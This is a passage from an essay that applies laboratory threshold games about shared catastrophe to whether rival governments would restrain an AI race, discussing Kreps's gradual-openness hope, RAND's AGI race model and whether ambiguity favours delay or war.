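The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. In the last three rows, only one group had any chance, at 7 per cent. The results for the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they may come from the same sessions. If so, the later study added 300 new players.

Cutting the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, but cutting it from 20 to 10 made a large difference. This is a problem for Kreps, who hopes that rivals can reduce the danger gradually as they become more open. If AI resembles the game, many small steps toward openness would make players more honest about their pledges without changing the outcome. Nobody knows how wide the range for AI is, but METR's margin of error was large even for a model it could test.

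The formula also gives some reason for hope, because it depends on the size of the loss and not on the number of players. If each player stood to lose €150, a €1 chip would be worth buying for any range up to about 158 chips, including the widest range in the experiment. Two governments that both expected to lose everything by crossing an AI threshold might therefore both hold back, even without knowing exactly where it was.

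### From the laboratory to a war cabinet

Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell their players that the games were about the climate, so the results could apply to any shared danger. A rivalry over AI is that kind of danger only if the main fear is that people will lose control of the technology. If the main fear is that one country will dominate the other, the country that crosses the threshold first may gain from it. In RAND's mathematical model of the AGI race, countries weigh the benefits of moving first against the risks of going faster, whereas the poker game offered no prize for moving first.

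The players also could not attack one another. Every group that fell short faced the wheel, whereas crossing a red line brings punishment only if a government decides to inflict it. The students played once, for small sums, and the experimenters had explained the odds. Leaders disagree about the odds, can inspect and renegotiate, and may have years to learn whether the other side keeps its word.

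The games are therefore only indirect evidence about war. If an unknown threshold makes it harder for rivals to agree on restraint, it removes one alternative to force, but the result could also be a race without a war. The same experiments offer some support for the view that ambiguity favours delay. Players who did not know the threshold refused to accept a certain loss of €1 to slightly reduce an uncertain one. A government considering a preventive attack would also be accepting certain losses to reduce an uncertain danger, and if its allies would benefit too, it might prefer to leave the attack to one of them.
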